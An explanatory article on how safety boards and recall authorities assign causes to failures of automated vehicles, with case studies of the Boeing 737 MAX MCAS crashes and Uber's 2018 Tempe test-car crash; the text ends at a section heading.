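# How accident investigations assign causes to failures of self-driving vehicles and robots

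## How investigators decide what caused a failure

Accident investigators establish how and why an accident happened, usually to prevent similar ones. Aviation has the most developed rules for this work, and road-safety agencies follow many of the same practices. Over the past decade, investigators have applied these methods to machines that steer themselves: driverless cars, cars that hold their lane while a human driver watches the road, delivery drones, warehouse robots, and a small helicopter on Mars.

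When a brake pipe bursts, investigators can examine the broken pipe. But a self-driving car can drive at normal speed into an obstacle in plain view of its cameras without any part having broken. Its makers may have designed it badly or tested it too little. The operator may have sent it down a road that its makers hadn't planned for, or expected it to do something that no system of its kind can do. The explanation investigators choose affects what remedy is needed and often who must pay for it.

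In the United States, two kinds of public body conduct most of these investigations. Safety boards look for causes to prevent similar accidents, while recall authorities determine whether a product has a defect that its manufacturer must fix. They may reach different conclusions about the same crash without either being wrong.

### Safety boards: parties, docket, probable cause

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates accidents in the air, on the railways, at sea, in pipelines and, in selected cases, on the roads. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, according to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*, so that it could examine a transport system whose regulators might have contributed to an accident. Under federal rules, as summarised in the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB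 Investigation Process*, its investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties and are not meant to determine rights, liabilities or blame. If the event turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead.

*The Investigative Process*, the NTSB's outline, lists the phases of an investigation as initial notification, fact-gathering, analysis, a final report, and follow-up on the recommendations. The phases overlap, since investigators who find an odd reading during analysis may go back to the manufacturer for more data. The agency tries to finish within 12 to 24 months, though it warns that the time can vary greatly with complexity and workload.

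The NTSB has about 400 employees and cannot supply all the expertise itself, so it names outside organisations as parties to an investigation. The NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the terms. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, is a party by law. Other organisations take part at the NTSB's discretion and only if they bring technical knowledge, and they may not send lawyers. The chairman of each working group writes a factual report, the parties check it for accuracy, and the NTSB places it in the public docket, the file of evidence on the accident. The parties do not take part in the analysis that follows, but they may submit their own proposed findings of cause, which also go into the docket.

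Letting a company supply evidence but not take part in the analysis matters more with an automated vehicle than with an ordinary bus. The company that wrote the software is often the only organisation able to decode the vehicle's logs or rerun the software on them, so the party with the most to lose also supplies much of the evidence. Keeping it out of the analysis protects the conclusion from the company's influence, but does much less to protect against gaps in the evidence it hands over.

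In the last step, the NTSB's five Board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause, the recommendations and any changes to the staff's draft (NTSB, 2024). A majority is enough, and members may file dissents, according to slides on the process hosted by the National Academies. The same slides list recommendations as the agency's "primary product". The probable cause is a formal statement of what produced the accident, often a sentence or two long and usually followed by contributing factors. The NTSB addresses its recommendations to regulators, manufacturers, states or companies, but cannot compel them to comply.

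The Board writes a statement of probable cause with prevention in mind, so it has reason to name things that somebody can change. A factor's absence from the statement is therefore weak evidence that the factor played no part.

Outside the United States, air accident investigators have the same purpose under *Annex 13* (2024) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. The annex makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation. The state where the accident happened normally leads. Other states have a right to take part, including the state of manufacture, which has jurisdiction over the company that did the final assembly. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that a state that lost many citizens can also send an expert, who may visit the scene and see the factual information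 that the lead state releases. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a flow chart from the airlines' trade association IATA, gives the timetable: a preliminary report with factual information within 30 days, a draft for the participating states to comment on, a public final report within 12 months, and an interim statement on each anniversary if the final report is late. Road crashes have no comparable international regime.

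The NTSB still has little experience investigating vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within stated conditions, without relying on a human driver. By April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two completed cases, involving a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas in 2017 and a test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Two more cases were open, both involving robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company.

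### Recall authorities: from complaint to Part 573 report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States, and its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) looks for safety defects, which are faults that pose an unreasonable risk to safety and oblige the manufacturer to recall the product. Unlike the NTSB, which investigates individual accidents, ODI investigates populations of vehicles.

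Most recalls happen without a formal investigation. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports 75,267 consumer complaints, 966 recalls and 88 formal investigations in 2019. Manufacturers often chose to recall after informal discussions with the agency. So for most recalls, the manufacturer's filing is the main public account of what went wrong, and government engineers have not written their own.

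When ODI opens a case, it usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, and a single reported incident can be enough to prompt one. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (October 2025) followed a media report of one robotaxi in Atlanta passing a stopped bus near children who were getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so ODI reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before. It set out to learn how the ADS performs around school buses, how Waymo designed it to comply with traffic laws around them, and how many similar incidents there had been.

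If the concern remains, ODI can upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which may involve inspections, tests, surveys and further demands on the manufacturer, according to the law firm Lemon Law Help. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for the preliminary evaluation and 18 for the engineering analysis. The targets were shorter when the Transportation Department's inspector general audited the office, at 120 days and under a year. Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations* reports that ODI missed them in 33 of the 35 investigations in the auditors' sample, though the DOT OIG summary of the audit credits the office with improving its data systems and its method of ranking risks. A manufacturer can replace the software of an ADS several times in 18 months, so the version on the road when the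 analysis ends may differ from the one that prompted it.

An investigation can justify a recall without finding the cause of the failure. In 1975, in a case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering fault behind them. This rule is sensible because it helps get dangerous vehicles off the road quickly.

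A manufacturer must report safety defects to NHTSA, but the regulation that lists the report's contents doesn't require it to state the cause. Once the manufacturer or NHTSA's administrator determines that a safety defect exists, the manufacturer has five working days to file a Part 573 report, named after the part of the federal regulations that governs it. Section 573.6, in NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), lists what the report must include. The manufacturer must identify the affected vehicles, explain how they differ from similar vehicles outside the recall, and estimate what percentage of the recalled vehicles actually have the defect. It must describe the defect's nature and physical location, the risk, and the remedy. It must also give a chronology of the events behind its decision, including warranty claims and field reports with their dates of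 receipt.

NHTSA's electronic recall form has a box headed "Describe the cause", with room for 6,000 characters. According to the *Manufacturer Recalls Portal (MRP) User Guidance* (2025), manufacturers must fill in the boxes for the defect and the safety risk, but they fill in the cause box "if applicable" and may do so up to five working days after learning the information. Waymo left the cause box empty in recall reports from 2025 and 2026.

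A reader can sometimes infer the cause of a failure from the recall. If the recall covers only cars with one software version, the fault probably came in with that version. If the remedy is a new map, the old map probably mattered. But a remedy only shows which change the company thought would be enough, and a company can suppress a symptom without knowing its cause. In practice, the recall process comes closest to testing a causal claim through the recall query, an NHTSA investigation into whether an earlier recall covered the right vehicles and fixed the defect. The agency aims to finish these investigations within eight months. If crashes of the same kind continue after the fix, the explanation behind it was wrong or incomplete.

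### What an automated driving system does

Investigators need to know what each part of a vehicle does before they can attribute a failure to one of them. Cameras, radar and usually lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings many times a second, while positioning equipment and a stored map determine the vehicle's location. Perception software then finds the objects in this data, classifies each one as, for example, a pedestrian, truck or plastic bag, and assigns it a position and speed. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software computes the vehicle's path and speed, and control software turns that plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

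Some of these parts are learned components, mostly neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Classification is nearly always learned, and prediction usually is. Planning has traditionally mixed learned parts with hand-written rules and numerical optimisation, and control is mostly conventional engineering. Some newer systems merge several stages into one large network.

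Each stage works on the output of the one before, so a failure often begins earlier than the stage where it shows. A description such as "the vehicle failed to brake in time" can therefore be true but explain almost nothing. The brakes and planner may have worked properly, while the classifier kept changing its label for a pedestrian and the prediction software started a new estimate with each change.

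Every ADS also has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to work. A robotaxi's ODD might be certain streets of one city, below a certain speed, in any weather except heavy snow. The makers' promise that the system can cope applies only within the ODD.

The boundary of a system's operational design domain (ODD) can change after a failure. In May 2026 NHTSA acknowledged a Waymo recall of 3,791 driving systems, under the heading *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (NHTSA, 2026). On higher-speed roads, the software could let a vehicle slow down and then drive into standing water. Waymo had no final remedy yet, but as an interim measure it tightened the weather restrictions on its operations and updated its maps, which in effect narrowed the ODD. One could accurately describe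 the same event as a software fault or as operation in weather the software could not handle, and the two descriptions suggest different remedies.

### Four labels for a failure

The possible explanations fall into four kinds, each with a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Aviation investigators already reason this way when they call something a contributing factor, meaning that the accident would have been less likely or less severe without it.

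Suppose a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus runs into steel pipes that stick out from the back of a parked truck. The shuttle's only lidar sits at knee height, and its beams pass under the pipes. The neural network that processes the camera images was trained on few such loads, and it classifies the road as clear. The manufacturer designed the shuttle for the campus ring road, but a month before the crash the hospital extended the route through its delivery yard.

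A design gap is a failure that a different specification or architecture, available at the time, would have prevented. This crash fits that definition because a second lidar on the roof would have detected the pipes.

A testing gap is a failure already present in the system that feasible testing before release would have revealed. A single drive past a loaded truck would have exposed this failure. Feasibility is hard to judge after a crash, because the right test is then obvious, while beforehand it was one of many thousands that the engineers might have run. It is also easy to forget that a test would have prevented the crash only if someone had acted on the result.

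A deployment gap is a failure caused by using a system outside what it was designed and tested for, or without the supervision or limits its safety relied on. The same shuttle probably would not have crashed on the ring road, since trucks do not unload there.

An intrinsic limit is a failure that better design, testing or use of the same kind of technology would not have prevented. The shuttle's crash was not one, since the roof lidar would have prevented it. This label is the hardest to establish because investigators must rule out every alternative, and a single comparable vehicle that handles the same scene safely would refute it. It also depends on how broadly they define "the same kind of technology", since a limit of cameras alone may not apply to cameras with lidar.

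Three of the four labels therefore fit the same crash, and the definitions don't determine which one to choose. Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA works through these labels, and agencies rarely use the terms. The labels are useful because applying one requires a specific claim about what would have changed the outcome, which someone can then check against the evidence.

The car industry's vocabulary overlaps only partly with this one. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without a malfunction, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and faulty code. ISO 21448 distinguishes two kinds of weakness. An insufficiency of specification means that the engineers' description of what the system should do was incomplete or wrong. A performance insufficiency means that the technology wasn't capable enough for the task, as when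 a camera cannot resolve a dark object at night. Either weakness can have no effect until the vehicle meets a triggering condition, which is a particular feature of a scene such as low sun or, in the shuttle's case, pipes at windscreen height.

An insufficiency of specification is roughly a design gap. A performance insufficiency may also be a design gap if a better sensor was on the market, or an intrinsic limit if none was. The standard has no type of cause that corresponds to the testing gap. It treats testing as a continuing effort to find unknown hazardous scenarios and reduce their number.

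The biggest difference concerns how people use the system. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. In a car with partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. A driver who stops watching has removed the supervision that the system's safety relied on, which makes the crash a deployment gap. But it was foreseeable that some drivers would stop watching, so under the standard the manufacturer was responsible for planning for it. Much of the argument over crashes with partial automation is about which of these two readings an investigator should adopt.

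### Chains of events and control structures

The choice of label reflects a broader choice about what an accident is. An older view, still common, treats an accident as the end of a chain of events, each leading to the next. The investigator starts from the collision and works backwards. The shuttle did not brake because the planner had not been given an obstacle to avoid, and this happened because the camera network and the lidar both missed the pipes. The investigator names the camera network's failure to detect the pipes as the cause, and the manufacturer retrains the network on pictures of overhanging loads.

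Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued for two decades that this method stops at an arbitrary point, because a chain of events has no natural beginning. Investigators tend to stop at the first abnormal-looking event they know how to fix, which is often an error by the person or part nearest to the accident. Her alternative, set out in a 2004 paper and later in the book *Engineering a Safer World*, is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a control problem. Every level of an organisation, from the brake computer up to the managers and the regulator, is supposed to enforce limits on the level below. Each controller acts on a model of what it controls and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents follow when a control action is missing, unsafe, badly timed or cut short, very often because the model is out of date.

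Leveson used this model to build an accident analysis method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). The analyst collects the facts of the loss, draws the control structure that should have prevented it, and works out what each controller did and why that seemed reasonable at the time. The analyst then looks for flaws that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication or schedule pressure, and finally draws up a programme of changes.

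CAST leads to a different cause for the shuttle crash, though the physical facts are the same. Somebody should have kept the shuttle away from places where objects can hang above its lidar beams. The hospital's transport manager approved the new route from a brochure that promised service on "any campus road". The manufacturer's engineers knew how low the lidar sat, but nobody told them about route changes. Remote supervisors had logged two near misses in the yard, but on a form that went to the hospital's insurance office. Under CAST, the cause is that the people who knew of the blind spot had no channel to the person who chose the routes, and the remedy is a rule that the manufacturer must approve every new route. Retraining the network would not have fixed this problem, so the shuttle could still have hit another unusual load.

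The systems view also has drawbacks. A CAST analysis tends to produce many unranked findings, which are of little use to an authority that must decide whether to demand a recall. It also doesn't fully solve the stopping problem, since an analyst can always go one level higher, from the company to the regulator and then to the legislature. And it depends on interviews and internal documents that outsiders often cannot get. A narrower finding, such as "the network missed the pipes", can be tested in a laboratory.

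Safety boards work somewhere between the two views. In *Safety in the Skies*, RAND urged the NTSB to write "a more expansive statement of causation" for air accidents. When the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, it examined the abilities of the ADS, the company's oversight of its safety driver, the company's safety culture, and state and federal policy on testing. That range would suit a CAST analyst. NHTSA's recall process doesn't include such a broad review, because the law directs it to the vehicle and its equipment.

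## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes: automation whose code could be read

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft of the same type dived into farmland southeast of Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor.

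MCAS had no learned components, only rules that engineers had written, so investigators could apply those rules to the flight recorder data and explain each movement of the tail. The Ethiopian, American and French investigators of the second crash agreed on what MCAS had done but disagreed about why the sensor failed and how much the pilots' actions mattered.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, these engines make the nose rise too easily. Certification rules require that a pilot must pull harder on the controls as the aircraft approaches a stall, in which the wing loses lift. Boeing added MCAS to restore that resistance. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

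The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. It could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. If the sensor reading passed a threshold, the flight control computer moved the stabiliser by an amount that depended on the angle and the aircraft's speed. The Ethiopian accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022) describes how MCAS returned the stabiliser roughly to its original position once the angle fell far enough. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

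With a working sensor, this cycle ends by itself because lowering the nose lowers the angle of attack. But a broken sensor can keep reading high whatever the aircraft does, so the five-second wait restarted every time a pilot trimmed and released the switch. Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral. A pilot who trimmed only part of the way began the next cycle with the aircraft still trimmed nose-down.

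On 737s, pulling back on the control column normally cuts off nose-down trim, and a startled pilot is likely to pull back anyway. But MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this older safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

In Boeing's first design, MCAS acted only in tight turns at high speed, when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high, and could move the stabiliser by up to about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. The stabiliser has less effect in slow air, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition, because a slow stall doesn't produce high g-forces. A single false angle reading could now trigger MCAS and move the stabiliser about four times as far. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic",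 and the certification rules accepted a single sensor at that grade.

### Lion Air 610: nine contributing factors

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the first crash. According to its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor so that it read about 21 degrees too high, and Lion Air's mechanics fitted it without detecting the error. MCAS activated on the next flight. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely in Jakarta. But their log entry didn't mention that switch or the stick shaker, the stall warning that had vibrated the control column throughout the flight. As a result, neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next crew had the information they needed to find the fault. On the flight the next morning,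 the captain trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who made shorter corrections and lost control of the aircraft.

KNKT listed nine contributing factors in chronological order, without ranking them. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes KNKT's definition of a contributing factor, which is the counterfactual one usual in aviation.

Relying on one sensor was a design gap, since the aircraft already had a second one. The version of MCAS that US regulators approved in 2020 compares the two sensors, stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more, and acts only once each time the angle rises too high. The redesign also rules out an intrinsic limit as the cause, because the same aircraft could do the job safely with different rules.

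The best example of a testing gap is how Boeing tested pilots' responses to an unwanted MCAS activation. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately. The NTSB examined this assumption and sent seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It found that Boeing had tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The test pilots felt the heavier controls and could see the trim wheel turning. But Boeing hadn't simulated a failed sensor, so the pilots didn't face the stick shaker and the speed and altitude alerts that such a failure triggers. A more realistic simulation was feasible before release, and would probably have shown that pilots could take much longer to respond.

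The NTSB wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX with all those alerts included and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways to check such assumptions on any airliner and standards for systems that help pilots see which fault to deal with first. According to testimony published by the US Senate Commerce Committee, the Indonesian investigators repeated all seven recommendations and added 25 of their own.

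KNKT also listed a fault in separate display software as a factor. Boeing's requirements called for an "AOA DISAGREE" alert on every MAX when the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. But the software delivered to Boeing showed the alert only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, as about 20% of airlines had. According to EAIB, Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and judged that it didn't affect safety. Investigators had both the requirements and the code, so they could tell that this software departed from a good specification, whereas MCAS had followed a bad one. There was also a gap in testing, since a simple check on an aircraft without the optional indicator would have exposed the fault. On the Lion Air aircraft, the alert might have led the mechanics to the faulty sensor.

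The remaining factors were mostly deployment gaps. MCAS depended on pilots to supervise it, but Boeing left it out of their manuals. That omission could equally count as a design gap if the manual is considered part of the product. The sensor repair, the log entry and the crew's handling of the emergency also fell short of what the design relied on. KNKT noted that instructors had already seen some of the same weaknesses in the Lion Air pilots during training.

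### Ethiopian Airlines 302: the same software with a new warning

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA warned in an emergency directive that one false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down commands. Ethiopian Airlines complied by revising its flight manual, but the software stayed the same, so this information was the only remedy in place when one of the airline's own planes crashed.

EAIB reconstructed that flight second by second from the recorders. Just after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one never exceeded 15.3. The left stick shaker started, and the captain's display began showing false speeds and altitudes. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. It engaged on the third attempt but disconnected itself about half a minute later.

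MCAS activated at 05:40:00, when the flaps were up. Over nine seconds it moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, where lower numbers mean more nose-down. The captain pulled back with about 90 pounds of force but trimmed for only two seconds. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS activated again. This time he interrupted it and trimmed for nine seconds. The first officer suggested switching off the stabiliser motor, and they switched it off about 38 seconds after the first activation. MCAS issued a third command soon afterwards, but the stabiliser didn't move.

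The switch stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser further but left it at 2.3 units, so the aircraft was still badly out of trim. The engines were still near takeoff power, and the speed soon passed the 340-knot limit. The first officer tried to trim by hand and told the captain that it wasn't working. For about two and a half minutes the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds, struggling to hold the nose up. Then they turned the motor back on and made two short trim inputs. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabiliser to 1 unit. The recordings ended 23 seconds after that activation began, with the aircraft descending at more than 33,000 feet a minute.

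The Ethiopian investigators named a single probable cause: repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false sensor reading, and an activation system they called "unrecoverable". AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces their wording. The contributing factors the investigators listed also all concerned MCAS, and the first was its reliance on one sensor.

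### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

The NTSB and France's air accident bureau, the BEA, took part in the Ethiopian investigation and agreed that MCAS had contributed to the crash. But they wanted changes to the draft report, and when they didn't get them, they asked the Ethiopian investigators to append their comments, as Annex 13 allows. The final report did not include either agency's comments in full. The NTSB (2022) then took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing its comments itself. The BEA did the same, and wrote in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* that the report linked to a document that did not represent its final comments.

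One disagreement was about why the sensor failed. Its manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, ran wind-tunnel tests and modelled how the vane might break. The BEA reported that Collins found only one scenario that fitted the data, in which an object, most likely a bird, hit the vane and broke it off along with the heater wires. According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB also considered a bird strike more likely than a defective sensor.

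Ethiopia's EAIB answered in its report that its investigators had walked the runway and its edges twice and found no bird remains or pieces of the vane. It also pointed to earlier problems with the aircraft, including erratic altitude readings in December 2018 and electrical faults in the days before the crash, and argued that a bird strike couldn't explain them. EAIB accepted that a bird might have been responsible, but declined to endorse Collins's conclusions because, it said, the company hadn't examined possible faults in the wiring or power supply, or Boeing's electrical installation and testing.

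The flight data fit a broken vane better than an electrical fault, although it is fair to object that Collins, as a supplier investigating its own part, had an interest in the answer. Each sensor contains two separate electrical units on one shaft, which feed different computers. One computer triggers the stall warning and the other corrects the speed and altitude readings, and the signals to both went wrong at once. The heater warning came on about four seconds later. It has a built-in delay of three to five seconds, so the heater probably lost power at about the same moment as the signals went wrong. A broken vane explains all of this with one event. An electrical fault would have had to disrupt both signals and the heater together while still producing values that passed the computers' validity checks. The runway search is weaker evidence, since the readings diverged near the far end of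 the search area and an aircraft at takeoff speed could have scattered debris beyond it.

The MCAS code shows what the software did with a reading of 74.5 degrees, but not what happened to the vane, so even knowing exactly how MCAS worked couldn't settle this question.

The other disagreement was about the crew, who the BEA said had made serious mistakes before MCAS activated. The stick shaker called for a stall procedure that includes disconnecting the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine power. Instead, the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, and the autothrottle stayed on. The pilots also didn't run the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which would have had them reduce power. Later they used too little electric trim, and the excessive speed made both the column and the manual trim wheel too heavy to manage. The BEA wanted the report to explain this behaviour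 through the pilots' training and experience. It also criticised the airline for telling pilots about MCAS through an electronic document system without checking whether they had understood.

The NTSB agreed, and wanted the probable cause to acknowledge that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, the former NTSB member John Lauber argued that the focus on Boeing would make the industry miss important safety lessons. EAIB's report discusses the crew's communication and training but includes neither in its list of causes. Africanews' *State investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 MAX crash* (2022) reported that when the report came out, its chief investigator again blamed Boeing for not disclosing the problems with MCAS early enough.

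National interests may have played a part, since Ethiopia owns the airline and Boeing is American. France's support for the American view carries some weight because France had less at stake, though a French company makes part of the engines.

Both sides had a plausible counterfactual. Without MCAS, the same pilots would have had a noisy, confusing flight with a false stall warning, but they probably would have landed. With MCAS, a crew that had trimmed fully and reduced power early might also have survived, as a Lion Air crew did the day before the first crash. But that crew had a third pilot to help, and the other two crews that faced the same failure lost their aircraft. In its 2019 recommendations, the NTSB warned against expecting pilots to respond correctly amid so many alerts. Its later position that the crew could have recovered is consistent with that warning only if it doesn't mean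 that the designers could rely on the crew to recover.

Investigators knew exactly what MCAS had done, which isn't always clear with a learned component, but they still had to decide whether to emphasise the software or its supervision. When US regulators let the MAX fly again in 2020, they required changes to both: new rules for MCAS, revised emergency procedures, and simulator training for pilots.

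## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS). The ADS was driving, and an ATG employee, whom the company called a vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

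*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), a paper on causal models of accountability, describes the explanations that other parties quickly offered. The police first blamed Herzberg, because crossing there was illegal. Volvo argued that its collision-avoidance system would have prevented the crash if Uber hadn't turned it off. Velodyne, which made the lidar, pointed out that its sensor could detect a pedestrian but didn't decide when to brake. None of these statements was plainly false, so investigators still had to decide which facts to call the cause.

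The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (HAR-19/03, 2019). ATG, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department were parties to the investigation, and ATG supplied the logs and played back the sensor data. Investigators could see which label the software gave Herzberg at each moment, but they had no written rule that explained each label, as investigators did for MCAS.

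### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the speed limit was 45 mph. These conditions were within the operational design domain set by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which allowed speeds up to 45 mph on mapped roads and didn't exclude driving at night. The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the automated driving system reported no sensor failures during the trip.

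The ADS labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal associated with its label. For example, the software usually predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

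The NTSB tabulated the logs as follows. All labels after the first came from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Vehicle and system actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35.1 | – | – | Car accelerates as the speed limit rises |
| 5.8 | 44.1 | – | – | Car reaches 44 mph |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path | First detection; radar estimates speed |
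| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static; not in the car's path | New object, no history, speed unknown |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's path | Label changed, no history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane; not in the car's path | Label unchanged; history and goal used |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and left lane; not in the car's path | History unavailable at each change |
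| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path | Label changed, no history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane; not in the car's path | Label unchanged; history and goal used |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path | ADS plans to steer around the object on the right; car already slowing for a planned turn |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Steering around no longer possible; action suppression begins |
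| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Suppression ends; alert sounds and gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel, which disengages the ADS |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, and the ADS tracked her until the crash. She was walking across the road the whole time, but each time the software changed its label for her, except the last, it predicted that she would stay where she was. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

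*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the crash as its example of how engineers debug a driving system, and traces the collision to this loss of history. The logs only partly support that explanation. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough to leave a little history, yet the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane with the traffic. It had assigned her a vehicle's goal the first time and a bicycle's the second. A longer history might have outweighed the wrong goal, but the logs can't show whether it would have.

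The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 metres per second cubed. In such cases the ADS held back its braking for one second, a delay called action suppression. ATG had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no danger. During that second the software checked the hazard and searched for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over, but the ADS did not alert the operator when the delay began.

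After the delay, if braking as hard as its limits allowed would prevent the collision, the ADS would brake that hard. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking harder would make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

ATG's braking limits mattered, as did the delay. ATG limited how quickly braking could increase, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph if the ADS had started braking immediately within those limits. The police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, well above the 0.71 g that ATG allowed.

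### Pedestrians outside a crosswalk

According to the NTSB, the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software didn't assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their movement, and only if it consistently labelled them as pedestrians. Herzberg was 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

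This explains the wrong predictions better than the wrong labels. In one passage, the NTSB wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. But in its analysis, it wrote that the system could identify pedestrians but wouldn't predict that they would jaywalk, and it attributed the wrong labels to the difficulty of identifying objects. If the first account is right, the software's treatment of crosswalks affected the label, and engineers could have changed that treatment. Under the second, the bicycle, the darkness or something else could have caused the wrong labels. Investigators could have tested these explanations by rerunning the scene without the bicycle, or with a crosswalk on the map, but the report describes no such test.

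The missing goal was a design gap, since ATG later added it. There was also a testing gap. ATG trained its operators on a closed course where motorised dummies played pedestrians, some of them jaywalking, and it could have used the same dummies to test the software. ATG had reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The median at the site also had a brick path that looked like a walkway, although signs told people not to cross there.

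ATG's crash records gave less warning. They listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the ADS driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. No test car had hit a pedestrian. A company that judged the software by those records could easily have thought other drivers were the main danger.

### Volvo's brakes, the second operator and the phone

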